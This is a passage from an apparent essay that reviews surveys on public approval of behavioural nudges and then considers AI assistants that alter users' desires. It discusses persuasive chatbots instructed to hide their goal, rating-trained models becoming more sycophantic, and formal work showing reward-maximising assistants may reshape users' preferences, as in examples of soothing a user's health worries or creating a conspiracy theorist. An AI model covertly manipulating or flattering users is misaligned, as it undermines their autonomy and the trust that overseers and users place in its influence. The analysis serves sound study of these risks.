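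Several of the explanations also included claims that the nudge was effective, for instance that it helps people avoid late fees or that research has shown it increases saving. People approve more of nudges they believe to be effective, so these claims could have cancelled out any discomfort about the mechanism. A cleaner test would use explanations that describe only the psychology behind the nudge.

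Some respondents may also have remembered an explanation from an earlier scenario when they judged the same intervention without it. If the survey software drew the scenarios independently, about two-thirds of respondents saw at least one intervention both with and without an explanation. The paper doesn't report checking whether the people who read explanations understood the nudges better.

An average effect of zero could also combine increases in approval for some interventions with decreases for others. With an explanation, approval of hiding or blurring account balances rose by about 0.15 points, and approval of telling people what others spend or save fell by about the same amount. But these two changes may be due to chance, because the differences across all eighteen pairs are not much larger than chance would produce.

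The average rating for manipulation rose from 2.76 to 3.23 when the text explained the credit card default. With roughly 410 ratings of each version, a gap of 0.47 points is very unlikely to be chance, even among 108 comparisons (eighteen pairs on six ratings). Van den Akker and Sunstein say that transparency had no effect in any scenario, so the table of averages may contain a misprint. If the figures are right, explaining this default made it seem considerably more manipulative but didn't lower approval, which went from 3.26 to 3.39. That would fit the experiments by Wachner and colleagues, in which telling people about unnoticed influence made them expect to feel less autonomous.

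### A small preference for deliberative interventions

The Australians approved of deliberative interventions more than automatic ones, as the Americans surveyed by Jung and Mellers had. The difference was 0.153 points, or about a seventh of a standard deviation. The next table gives the average approval of each intervention, combining its two versions.

| Method | Kind | To spend less | To save more |
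|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Automatic | 3.33 | 3.66 |
| What other people do | Automatic | 3.44 | 3.57 |
| Automatic payment | Automatic | 3.18 | 3.77 |
| Hiding or blurring the balance | Automatic | 2.98 | 3.29 |
| Deciding in advance about a tax refund | Automatic | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Personalised feedback | Automatic | 3.57 | 3.49 |
| Yearly totals and long-term projections | Deliberative | 3.53 | 3.63 |
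| Comparing the total to the price of a car | Deliberative | 3.48 | 3.52 |
| Feedback on a budget or savings goal | Deliberative | 3.66 | 3.76 |

Most of the gap comes from three unpopular interventions, the two that hide or blur a balance and the automatic payment of bills. In a simple average over all the scenarios, the deliberative interventions are 0.14 points ahead, but without these three the lead falls to 0.04. People may dislike them for reasons unrelated to deliberation. Someone who can't see her exact balance can't easily tell whether she can afford something, and automatic bill payments can empty an account at a bad time. The most popular intervention was also automatic, a regular transfer into savings on payday. Van den Akker and Sunstein warn that attitudes to a few interventions may explain the difference.

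The classification is also debatable. The researchers count it as automatic to ask people, weeks before a tax refund arrives, how much of it they want to save, though this seems designed to make them think. They also count as automatic a message telling a customer how much she spends on takeaway coffee, but count as deliberative a message telling her how much of her eating-out budget she has used. Counting the refund question and the coffee message as deliberative would widen the gap to 0.18 points. As in the American study, the size of the preference depends on how the researchers classify the nudges, but here it is small either way.

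The default for credit card repayments scored slightly below the other interventions on approval, benefit and ethics. The savings account default scored above them on benefit, and people were 0.23 points more willing to use it. This second result is an exception to Turetski and colleagues' finding that defaults are among the least acceptable methods for nearly every aim. It is understandable, because opening an account costs the customer nothing and no money moves into it until she decides to transfer some.

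People also preferred interventions to increase saving over those to reduce spending, much as people in the supermarket experiment by Vugts and colleagues preferred encouragement over discouragement. But the paired interventions weren't true opposites. The largest gap in approval was between transferring wages into savings and paying bills automatically, which do quite different things for a customer. Without that pair, the saving interventions' lead in average approval falls from 0.175 to 0.12 points.

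Age made a bigger difference than any of these features. Approval was 0.12 points lower with each step up in age group, such as from 25–34 to 35–44, so the predicted gap between people around 30 and people around 70 is almost half a point. For each additional correct answer on a three-question financial knowledge quiz, people rated the interventions 0.21 points less manipulative but were 0.10 points less willing to use them. Perhaps people with more financial knowledge saw nothing wrong with the help but didn't need it.

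### Naming the bank, and a bank's own study

People were 0.065 points less willing to use an intervention if their bank applied it, with an average of 3.197 instead of 3.261. The difference is statistically reliable but only about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and people were still slightly more willing than unwilling on average.

This is a weak test of how much the sponsor matters. Everyone answered the two questions one after the other, so many people may have repeated their first answer to be consistent. Many scenarios had already mentioned financial institutions, card providers or apps before the first question, so it wasn't free of sponsors. The second question asked about "my bank", which people have chosen and may trust more than banks in general. Both questions concern willingness to use an intervention, not approval of it.

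The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the research and employs van den Akker. A bank benefits from evidence that customers like its nudges, so it matters which ones the study tested. All of them help people to save, spend less or manage their bills, and none encourages borrowing or promotes an investment product. Van den Akker and Sunstein describe how the Dutch bank ING caused public outrage by using transaction data to identify new parents and steer them towards investing for their babies. The Australian averages can't be used to predict approval of nudges like that one.

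The researchers also departed from the plan they had published in advance. They reported one statistical model for each rating instead of three, included 100 people from a pilot, and replaced ordinary regression with a mixed model. The last change is an improvement, because ordinary regression treats eight ratings from one person as if they came from eight people. The changes don't explain the main results, which were similar in the planned analysis. There, explaining an intervention changed approval by −0.002 points, and deliberative interventions led by 0.138.

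### A Dutch study of financial decisions

*The acceptability of behavioural interventions in financial decision-making*, a study from the Netherlands, reviewed 32 earlier studies. None was only about financial decisions, while eleven were only about health, eight of them about healthy eating. The researchers suspected that this focus on health had made nudges in general look more popular than they are, because few people object to healthy eating.

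Their own results give this some support. On a five-point index that combined acceptability with ratings of manipulation, resistance and threat to freedom of choice, the seven interventions averaged between 2.83 and 3.67. Information scored highest and telling people what others do scored lowest. Defaults and active choice both scored above the midpoint. But the 684 panel members were an unusual sample. They were relatively wealthy and strongly interested in finance, their average age was 62, and only 17 percent were women. The age difference matters if older Dutch people are as lukewarm about financial nudges as older Australians.

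Unlike the Australians, the Dutch participants each read about only one sponsor, either policymakers or financial companies. The researchers expected interventions from policymakers to be more acceptable, but six of the seven were about equally acceptable from either sponsor. The default was slightly more acceptable from companies (3.32 against 3.14), which the researchers considered too small a difference to matter in practice. Still, this difference is almost three times as large as the effect of naming a bank in Australia.

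They suggest that Dutch people distrusted policymakers and financial companies about equally in April 2018. This is plausible, but they didn't measure trust. Equal distrust would also explain why the sponsor mattered so much more in the American experiments that named Bush or Obama, since those respondents liked one president but not the other.

The strongest predictor of acceptability was how much people thought an intervention would influence their own decisions. For each additional point of expected influence on a five-point scale, acceptability was between 0.21 and 0.37 points higher, depending on the intervention. Expected influence on other people was associated with higher acceptability for information, but with lower acceptability for social norms and for changing how options are presented.

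A person might welcome a tool she expects to help her and worry about one she expects to pressure other people. But this pattern is hard to interpret because three of the index's four items concern manipulation, resistance and freedom of choice, so people who think a tool strongly influences others may score it lower almost by definition. The link with influence on oneself is also only a correlation. Participants expected all seven interventions to influence other people more than themselves.

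### Whether nudges still work when people know about them

Explaining a nudge could change what people do even if it doesn't change whether they approve. The philosopher Luc Bovens argued in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark". If he was right, a government would have to give up some of a nudge's effectiveness to be open about it.

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 effects from 23 publications that compared nudges with and without a message disclosing them. Of these effects, 55 were about behaviour. On average, people were slightly *more* likely to follow the disclosed nudge, by 0.12 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). If half of people followed a nudge without the message, roughly 55 percent would follow it with the message.

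This effect is small and fragile, though Bruns and colleagues describe it in their introduction as robust and medium-sized. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when researchers don't publish disappointing results. Two standard corrections for this problem reduced the estimate to −0.09 and −0.04, neither clearly different from zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. In the studies that also had a group without any nudge, disclosed and undisclosed nudges worked about equally well. An earlier version of the paper, with Maniadis as corresponding author, also found no difference in effectiveness.

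The evidence is also narrow. Defaults account for 103 of the 117 effects, and only two of the behavioural effects come from field experiments. Both concerned food, and together they showed almost no effect of disclosure (0.02). We can reasonably conclude that telling people about a default doesn't usually stop it working, at least when little is at stake, but we shouldn't expect disclosure to make a nudge work better.

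Michaelsen gives several reasons to be cautious about even the first conclusion. In the most common task, participants decide whether to answer extra survey questions without pay, so following the default does the researcher a favour. Some disclosure messages come close to asking for that favour, such as one stating that by complying "you guarantee that we will be able to accomplish our research objectives". Many participants also need the researchers' approval to get paid. People who comply under these conditions might ignore the same message from a tax office. In an experiment by Paunov and colleagues, the disclosure message alone changed behaviour, and its effect was nominally larger than that of the default it was meant to disclose.

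Many participants also don't understand the disclosure. In several studies that checked, about half or fewer correctly answered simple multiple-choice questions about it. Other people notice a nudge without being told, as in one student sample where 71 percent spotted a default. If participants who received the disclosure know little more about the nudge than those who didn't, the two groups will probably behave alike, even if real awareness would change behavior.

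A few of the experiments did find that disclosure weakened a nudge. Gråd and colleagues set a default that gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity, and disclosing it reduced the share of participants who donated from 62 to 50 percent. When Steffel and colleagues disclosed a default in a hypothetical choice of apartment features, fewer people accepted luxury features, but just as many accepted environmentally friendly ones. A third experiment found that disclosure weakened a nudge towards a riskier lottery. These results suggest that people use the information to resist nudges towards things they don't want. Michaelsen similarly guesses that the effect of disclosure depends on how well the nudge fits a person's values and interests. The existing experiments can't confirm this, because most of them tested nudges towards low-stakes, uncontroversial choices.

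### How people feel about a nudge they have experienced

The other 62 effects in the meta-analysis concern people's reactions, such as how satisfied they were with their choice, how much they trusted the source, and whether they felt the nudge threatened their freedom. Most of these people had made a choice under a nudge, unlike the Australians, who had only read about one. Bruns and colleagues found no clear effect of disclosure on favourable reactions (0.04 standard deviations) or on unfavourable ones (0.05). The upper limit for unfavourable reactions was 0.10, so disclosure doesn't seem to upset people much. The Australian ratings fit this result, though the experiments rarely measured approval directly.

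It may matter more when people find out about a nudge than how much they are told. According to Michaelsen, in the two studies that looked at this, telling people about a default in advance did not damage their opinion of whoever had set it. But in two experiments where people learned about the default only after choosing, they thought less of the person or organisation responsible. An approval survey can't detect this reaction, because respondents read a description of the nudge before judging it.

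## What the surveys imply for AI systems that change what users want

An AI assistant can reorder options, send reminders and explain risks, much as a canteen or a government can. But it deals with each person individually and can keep adjusting its methods until one works. Over months, it may change what that person likes as well as what they choose. It is hard to find surveys directly about whether people think an AI system should be allowed to change their desires. The closest ones cover personalised services and chatbots that try to change people's opinions.

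### What people accept from algorithms

In autumn 2019, the polling company Dalia Research surveyed about 1,000 people each in Germany, Great Britain and the United States for the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Respondents rated how acceptable it was for websites to use data about them to personalise various services. They could choose between two answers on the acceptable side and two on the unacceptable side. The table gives the percentage who found each service acceptable. (The published results sometimes give the percentage who found a service unacceptable, which the table subtracts from 100.)

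| Personalised service | Germany | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film and music recommendations | 77 | 84 | 88 |
| Shopping recommendations | 77 | 82 | 89 |
| Search results | 63 | 60 | 71 |
| Front pages of online newspapers | 48 | 46 | 60 |
| Social media news feeds | 43 | 49 | 62 |
| Political advertising | 39 | 39 | 49 |

People readily accepted personalisation for films and shopping, but were warier of it in politics and, in the two European countries, in news. Many also approved of a service while objecting to the data collection it depends on. Sixty-three percent of Germans accepted personalised search results, and 63 percent objected to web services recording their browsing and search history, so at least a quarter held both views. Some of them may not have known that the personalisation depends on the recording. A person who approves of a service therefore doesn't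 necessarily approve of how it works.

This survey is now only a baseline, because few people had used a modern chatbot in 2019. The questions also presented personalisation as matching a service to users, without mentioning that years of film recommendations might change which films they enjoy.

More recent research shows that people care how a system learns about them. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries about six ways to personalise a chatbot. Acceptability averaged 74.2 out of 100 for active methods, in which users state their preferences or rate the chatbot's answers. It averaged 52.5 for passive methods, in which the system infers preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological characteristics. People found chat history useful but rated it lower for autonomy. All the participants had agreed to return for a second study of chatbots,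 and about a third used such systems daily, so the wider public may be less accepting.

Other survey questions about chatbots also don't cover changes in what users want. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which tests how language models influence users' views, includes poll items on whether chatbots should draw on a user's online activity, seem human or allow romantic relationships. A chatbot could do any of these without trying to change what the user wants.

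### Chatbots that try to persuade

Experiments on political chatbots come closer, because they ask people to judge a deliberate attempt to change their minds. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to name an issue that mattered to them. Participants then imagined hearing from a campaign that disagreed with them. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether a human or an AI chatbot contacted them. The table shows the effects in points on seven-point scales.

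| Rating | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK | AI instead of human, US | AI instead of human, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Threat to freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.23 | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |

Persuasion and AI each lowered acceptability by between a third and two-fifths of a standard deviation. But persuasion made people feel much more threatened than AI did, so people seem to object to AI for some reason other than pressure. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people consider a machine the wrong kind of messenger for politics. They also predicted that persuasion would lower acceptability more when it came from an AI, but found no sign of this in either country.

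These results probably overstate how much users would resist a personal assistant. Participants had not asked to hear from the campaign, which opposed them on an issue they cared about, whereas users choose their assistants and often want advice from them.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 1,500 British adults actually talked to a chatbot, each about one of 60 policy issues. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence and to hide that goal. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions.

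| Disclosure | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no meaningful difference, probably because at least 98 percent of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Learning the instructions roughly halved the effect. People who learned them also rated the campaign's methods 0.34 points less acceptable than people who saw only the label, and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. On this evidence, telling people this does little to protect them from persuasion if they already know it.

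The result looks different from the Australian finding that explaining a financial nudge didn't change approval. But the Australians knew each nudge's purpose even without the explanation, while the British participants were learning about a purpose that the chatbot had concealed. People may care more about a hidden purpose than a hidden method. The disclosure card revealed the purpose, the method and the concealment together, though, so the British experiment can't show which of them people minded.

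All these experiments concern opinions, not tastes. A person who changes her mind about a policy because of an argument can later check whether the argument was sound, but if she has lost her taste for something, she may have no claim to check.

### Recommendations for the person a user wants to be

Recommendation systems usually learn from what people click, and people often click on things they wish they didn't. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built systems that personalised recommendations in real time, based on either a person's actual preferences or what she would ideally like to choose. In an experiment with 6,488 people, recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but the people who received them felt better off, were more likely to think their time well spent,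 and were willing to pay more for the service.

Like the studies of motivation and nudges, this supports the idea that a system should serve a user's own goals. It also suggests that a company whose system optimizes for clicks may be giving up some of what customers would pay for. But the system helped people act on ideals they already had, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would want an algorithm to bring their everyday appetites into line with those ideals, or to give them new ones.

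Even a person who wants to change may not want to change completely. Someone who wishes she watched fewer thrillers and more documentaries might welcome a list with documentaries at the top, but still be sorry if thrillers began to bore her.

### From approval to permission

Reisch and Sunstein deny that citizens' views should settle policy questions, including the ethical ones. They do write that public approval "can serve as a kind of permission slip", and they suggest that it may have some value as evidence if large groups tend to judge well. Suppose a survey found that 80 percent of people approved of assistants that reduce their users' appetite for junk food. On Reisch and Sunstein's view, that result would not settle whether a company may build such an assistant and turn it on for everyone.

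Even if most people approve, the company needs a reason why a majority's opinion entitles it to act on everybody. An elected government has at least part of such a reason, because citizens give it authority and can vote it out, and it has to defend its policies in public. Even then, a majority can't authorise everything, as the popular but probably unconstitutional surname default shows. A company has no electorate. Its customers authorise it to provide a service, but each does so only for herself, and only for the service as she understood it.

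The company could make the weaker claim that 80 percent approval is evidence that the assistant is good for people. The strength of that evidence depends on what the respondents knew. People often misjudge which nudges work, and hardly anyone can have knowingly lived with an assistant that changed their tastes. Respondents may also be thinking of other people's diets instead of their own.

If nine out of ten patients approve of an operation, the hospital has a good reason to offer it, but the surgeon still needs each patient's consent before operating. A canteen's layout is different because everyone who eats there shares it, so a majority vote is a reasonable way to choose it. An AI assistant is more like the surgeon, because it can treat each user differently and ask her first.

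### From public policies to private, adaptive systems

Respondents to the nudge surveys judged policies that would be the same for everyone. An assistant may treat two users with the same goal quite differently, and neither can see what the other gets. If the assistant chooses its method only after learning about the user, a survey can describe only its aim. "An assistant that helps people drink less sugar" could pass on a dentist's advice, or it could learn to mention a user's late father's diabetes in the evenings, when she is tired. Respondents who approve of the description might accept the first method and be appalled by the second.

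The company's motive matters to people too, but a user can't easily tell from a friendly conversation whether the company profits from the advice. Schleef (2026) first measured people's preferences and then had them choose with the help of a recommendation algorithm. People chose options they had ranked higher when the algorithm served only their interests than when it was biased, although they were free to choose in both cases.

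A company could also train its system to win approval, which would make approval a worse measure of whether the system serves its users. Kirk and colleagues compared a standard language model with versions trained on people's ratings of earlier conversations. People preferred the trained versions. After a full conversation, the odds of ranking the personally trained version first were about 1.7 times those for the standard model. But training also increased the models' sycophancy, their tendency to flatter and agree with users too much, by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale, and their attempts to build a relationship with the user by 0.63 points. People gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even after the researchers accounted for response length.

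The models also gave more specific answers, which raised people's ratings more than flattery did, so flattery doesn't fully explain the preference. Another language model scored all these traits, and the study didn't follow users long enough to show whether the flattery harmed them. Still, a model can learn to please the people who rate it, a problem the nudge surveys didn't have because a default pension doesn't learn from ratings.

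Ratings can also stay the same while behaviour changes. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that personalising an AI system changed what people did when it helped them make decisions, but found no matching change in how much they trusted or liked it, or in how competent they thought it was. People did report feeling more influenced when the system used personal context. Encouragingly, this suggests that users can sometimes notice influence. But a company that monitored only trust and satisfaction would have missed that influence.

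Good reviews from an assistant's users can't show that its influence on them is harmless. Users might rate it highly because it flatters them, and they might keep doing so while it changes their behaviour in ways they wouldn't have chosen.

### From steering a choice to changing a desire

If a nudge changes a person's choices but not her desires, she can still judge it by those desires. A man who wants to cut down on beer can ask whether the pub's straight glasses helped. If an AI assistant removes his desire for beer, he may be pleased afterwards, but his pleasure comes partly from the influence he is judging. We therefore can't apply Thaler and Sunstein's standard, "better off, as judged by themselves", until we specify whether the person judges before or after the change.

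De Ridder and colleagues concluded that people can't be nudged into something they don't want. Even if that is true, that limit offers little protection against an AI system that can first change what people want.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem formally. In one example, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. In a variation, the designers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her instead. Alice does end up satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

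A standard model of an AI system's task adds up a fixed set of ratings over time. Carroll and colleagues let the ratings depend on the person's state of mind, so that the total becomes

$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, $a_t$ is what the system does, $s_{t+1}$ is the situation that follows, and $R_{\theta}$ is the rating that a person in state of mind $\theta$ would give. The designers must choose which $\theta$ to use for the rating. The researchers compare eight ways of choosing, most of which resemble methods that engineers or theorists have used or proposed.

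A simple example with invented numbers shows how much this choice matters. A woman likes sugary drinks and hasn't asked for help. Each day for 30 days, her assistant can either try to reduce her taste for them or leave her alone. She rates a day of being left alone at 0, whether or not she has the taste. While she has it, she would rate a day of the assistant's efforts at −2. One such day removes the taste, and after that she rates each day of these efforts at +1. If the assistant stops, the taste returns.

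| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Score for working on her taste | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hers on each day, as she is that day | −2 + 29 = 27 | Changes her |
| Final | Hers at the end, for all 30 days | 30 | Changes her |
| Initial | Hers at the start, for all 30 days | −60 | Leaves her alone |
| Natural shifts | Hers as she would have been without the assistant | −60 | Leaves her alone |
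| Constrained real-time | Hers on each day, but the assistant mustn't change her tastes | Ruled out | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic | Hers today, ignoring the future | −2 | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged | Whichever version of her the designers consider right | −60 or 30 | Depends on the designers |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of her, each of which must find it at least as good as being left alone | −60 and 30 | Leaves her alone |

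The facts and her ratings are the same in every row. Under the real-time rule, changing her becomes worthwhile on the fourth day, when her later approval outweighs her initial objection. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that a system that follows the real-time rule and plans far enough ahead will change a person's mind if the change is one-way and would make her sufficiently more satisfied on average than she could be without it. They argue that recommendation systems that learn to maximise engagement over time roughly follow the real-time rule, and that training language models on people's ratings of finished answers resembles the final rule.

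The cautious rules have problems too. If the woman asks the assistant to help her lose the taste, and so rates each day of help at +1 from the beginning, seven of the eight rules allow the help. The constrained rule forbids any change to her tastes, so it still forbids the help. It would also stop a teacher from helping a student to enjoy maths. A system that follows a person's initial wishes can also make that person miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant motivates him to become one, and he then hates the life.

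We can't identify the right rule from the mathematics. The case of the unrequested drinks assistant has the same structure as another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, in which a system turns a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist who is then glad to see more conspiracy theories. Most people would probably mind Bob's change far more than a lost taste for cola. As the researchers point out, changing the story can change our moral intuitions without changing the formal problem.

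When strangers are surveyed, the system hasn't changed the people who answer, but they aren't the person whose desires are at stake, and she may value her evening cola more than they do. Users surveyed after the change are the people affected, but the change may have influenced their answers. The 90 percent approval of the vegetarian default at a conference was good evidence about that nudge, because one lunch was unlikely to change what people thought of vegetarian food. Similar approval would be much weaker evidence about an assistant that had spent a year changing its users' tastes.

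Later approval is still some evidence that a change was good. People are often right to be glad that a friend or a teacher changed what they enjoy, and they may now understand something they couldn't have understood before. But if the assistant could have made the user just as happy and grateful to love cola, her gratitude for losing the taste is weak evidence that she is better off. Her approval counts for more if she still approves after learning how the assistant changed her taste and spending some time without the assistant.

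### An assistant that reduces the wish for sugary drinks

Suppose an assistant tries to make a user want fewer sugary drinks. She may or may not have asked for this, and the assistant may give her reasons or use cues she doesn't notice.

| | By reasons | By unnoticed cues |
|---|---|---|
| **She asked** | It explains what sugar does to her teeth and sleep, and discusses why she reaches for a cola | It always mentions water first and describes sugary drinks in slightly unappetising words |
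| **She didn't ask** | It raises the same points on its own initiative while helping her with the shopping | It uses the same order and the same words without telling her |

Judging by the surveys, people would approve most when a user asks an AI to change what she wants and it does so by giving her reasons. People accept nudges more readily when they have their own reasons for wanting the goal, and Americans supported information far more than defaults with the same aim. The request also resembles the active personalisation that Kirk and colleagues found most acceptable. But the studies asked about help with choosing, and someone who wants help to drink less cola may assume that she will still like it. No study cited here examined how people would feel about losing the pleasure as well as the habit.

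*She asked, and it uses unnoticed cues.* Most people would probably approve of this too, though perhaps by a smaller majority. In Petrescu and colleagues' experiment on sugary drinks, mentioning unnoticed influence didn't lower acceptance. In Felsen and colleagues' study, people who wanted help were more favourable even to the covert programmes.

However, asking for a result doesn't necessarily mean accepting every way of achieving it. The assistant could ask her in advance whether it may use cues she won't notice, so that she knows about the method without having each cue pointed out. We don't know whether people would agree to that, or whether they would still be glad of it six months later. The sugary drinks experiment provides no evidence on either question, because its measures were meant to reduce how much people drink, not how much they like the drinks.

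*She didn't ask, and it gives reasons.* Europeans strongly supported calorie labels and health campaigns, which also give people reasons they didn't ask for. But unlike a label, an assistant can respond to her, and if it keeps returning to the subject, it is trying to persuade her. Americans and Britons rated political contact as less acceptable and much more threatening when it aimed to persuade instead of inform. The best guess is that people would accept a single remark about sugar but grow less tolerant as the assistant persisted.

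Reasons can also mislead. The political chatbot used facts and evidence but hid its aim, and people thought worse of the campaign when they found out. An assistant that mentions only the true facts that favour water gives reasons in a narrow sense, but it doesn't help the user weigh them. It would also matter if a bottled-water company had paid for the advice. The sponsor studies suggest users would mind, but those studies didn't test advice from a trusted assistant.

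*She didn't ask, and it uses unnoticed cues.* Approval should be lowest here, because the assistant has neither her request nor an open method. People liked passive personalisation less than active personalisation, and they disliked learning that a chatbot had a concealed purpose. But we can't conclude that most people would object. Many people in the country surveys accepted even subliminal health advertising, and they might accept the assistant because they think everyone should drink less sugar.

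Their approval would also matter least in this case, because respondents would be approving of something done to other people, or to themselves in the abstract, while the user herself had no chance to refuse. Asking her later whether she is satisfied wouldn't solve the problem either. She might rate the assistant as highly as before because she never noticed the cues, or more highly because she now enjoys water.

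### Design standards and individual consent

There is a good case in this evidence for two working standards: designers should make sure an influence fits the user's goals, and they should be open about it. To learn those goals, designers can ask users about their ideals, and recommendations based on ideal preferences left people feeling better off. To be open, they can publish the instructions they give a chatbot, and disclosing these weakened the chatbot's persuasion without stopping people from talking to it. Designers also can't avoid the issue by deciding to have no influence. Carroll and colleagues argue that most systems will affect their users' preferences whether or not anyone intends it.

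A supporter of these standards can add that strict consent would be impractical. An assistant shapes its users' tastes slightly with every recipe and every joke, and nobody could approve each of these influences in advance. A user who has to click "agree" fifty times a day will soon stop reading what she is agreeing to. The supporter may say that the assistant already respects her if it keeps to goals she has stated and is open about its methods.

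The opposing view is that no majority can consent on behalf of one person. If 80 percent of people approve of an assistant that changes tastes, the other 20 percent still have as much claim to their own tastes as anyone else. A person can quickly opt out of a default meal and restore the original choice. But a person whose taste has changed may not want the old one back, so the right to opt out protects her less when she might need it more. In this respect, changing a desire differs seriously from most of the nudges in the surveys.

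Openness and goal alignment don't fully answer this objection. An assistant could openly tell a user that it is reducing her taste for sugar and still have no right to do it. It could also serve her goal of being healthier while overriding another of her goals, such as enjoying a cola with her grandchildren. Its designers would have to decide which goal counts, and they can't learn from an approval survey which one she would choose.

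The practical argument against asking for consent is strong for small, incidental influences but weak for deliberate attempts to change a particular desire. Unlike a government, an assistant is already talking to the person it would influence, so it has less excuse for not asking. It can ask whether she would like to lose her taste for sugary drinks, explain how it would try to change that taste, and check again later.

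But consent counts only under some conditions. If the assistant can change what she wants, it can also change what she agrees to, so it should ask before it starts influencing her, and without steering her toward a yes. The default matters too, because many people will do nothing and end up with whatever the company has chosen. And because her first decision may be a mistake, as the reluctant poet's was, she needs a way to reconsider that doesn't rely only on her changed desires. For example, the assistant could keep a record of what she originally asked for and why, and stop trying to influence her for a while before asking whether she wants to continue.
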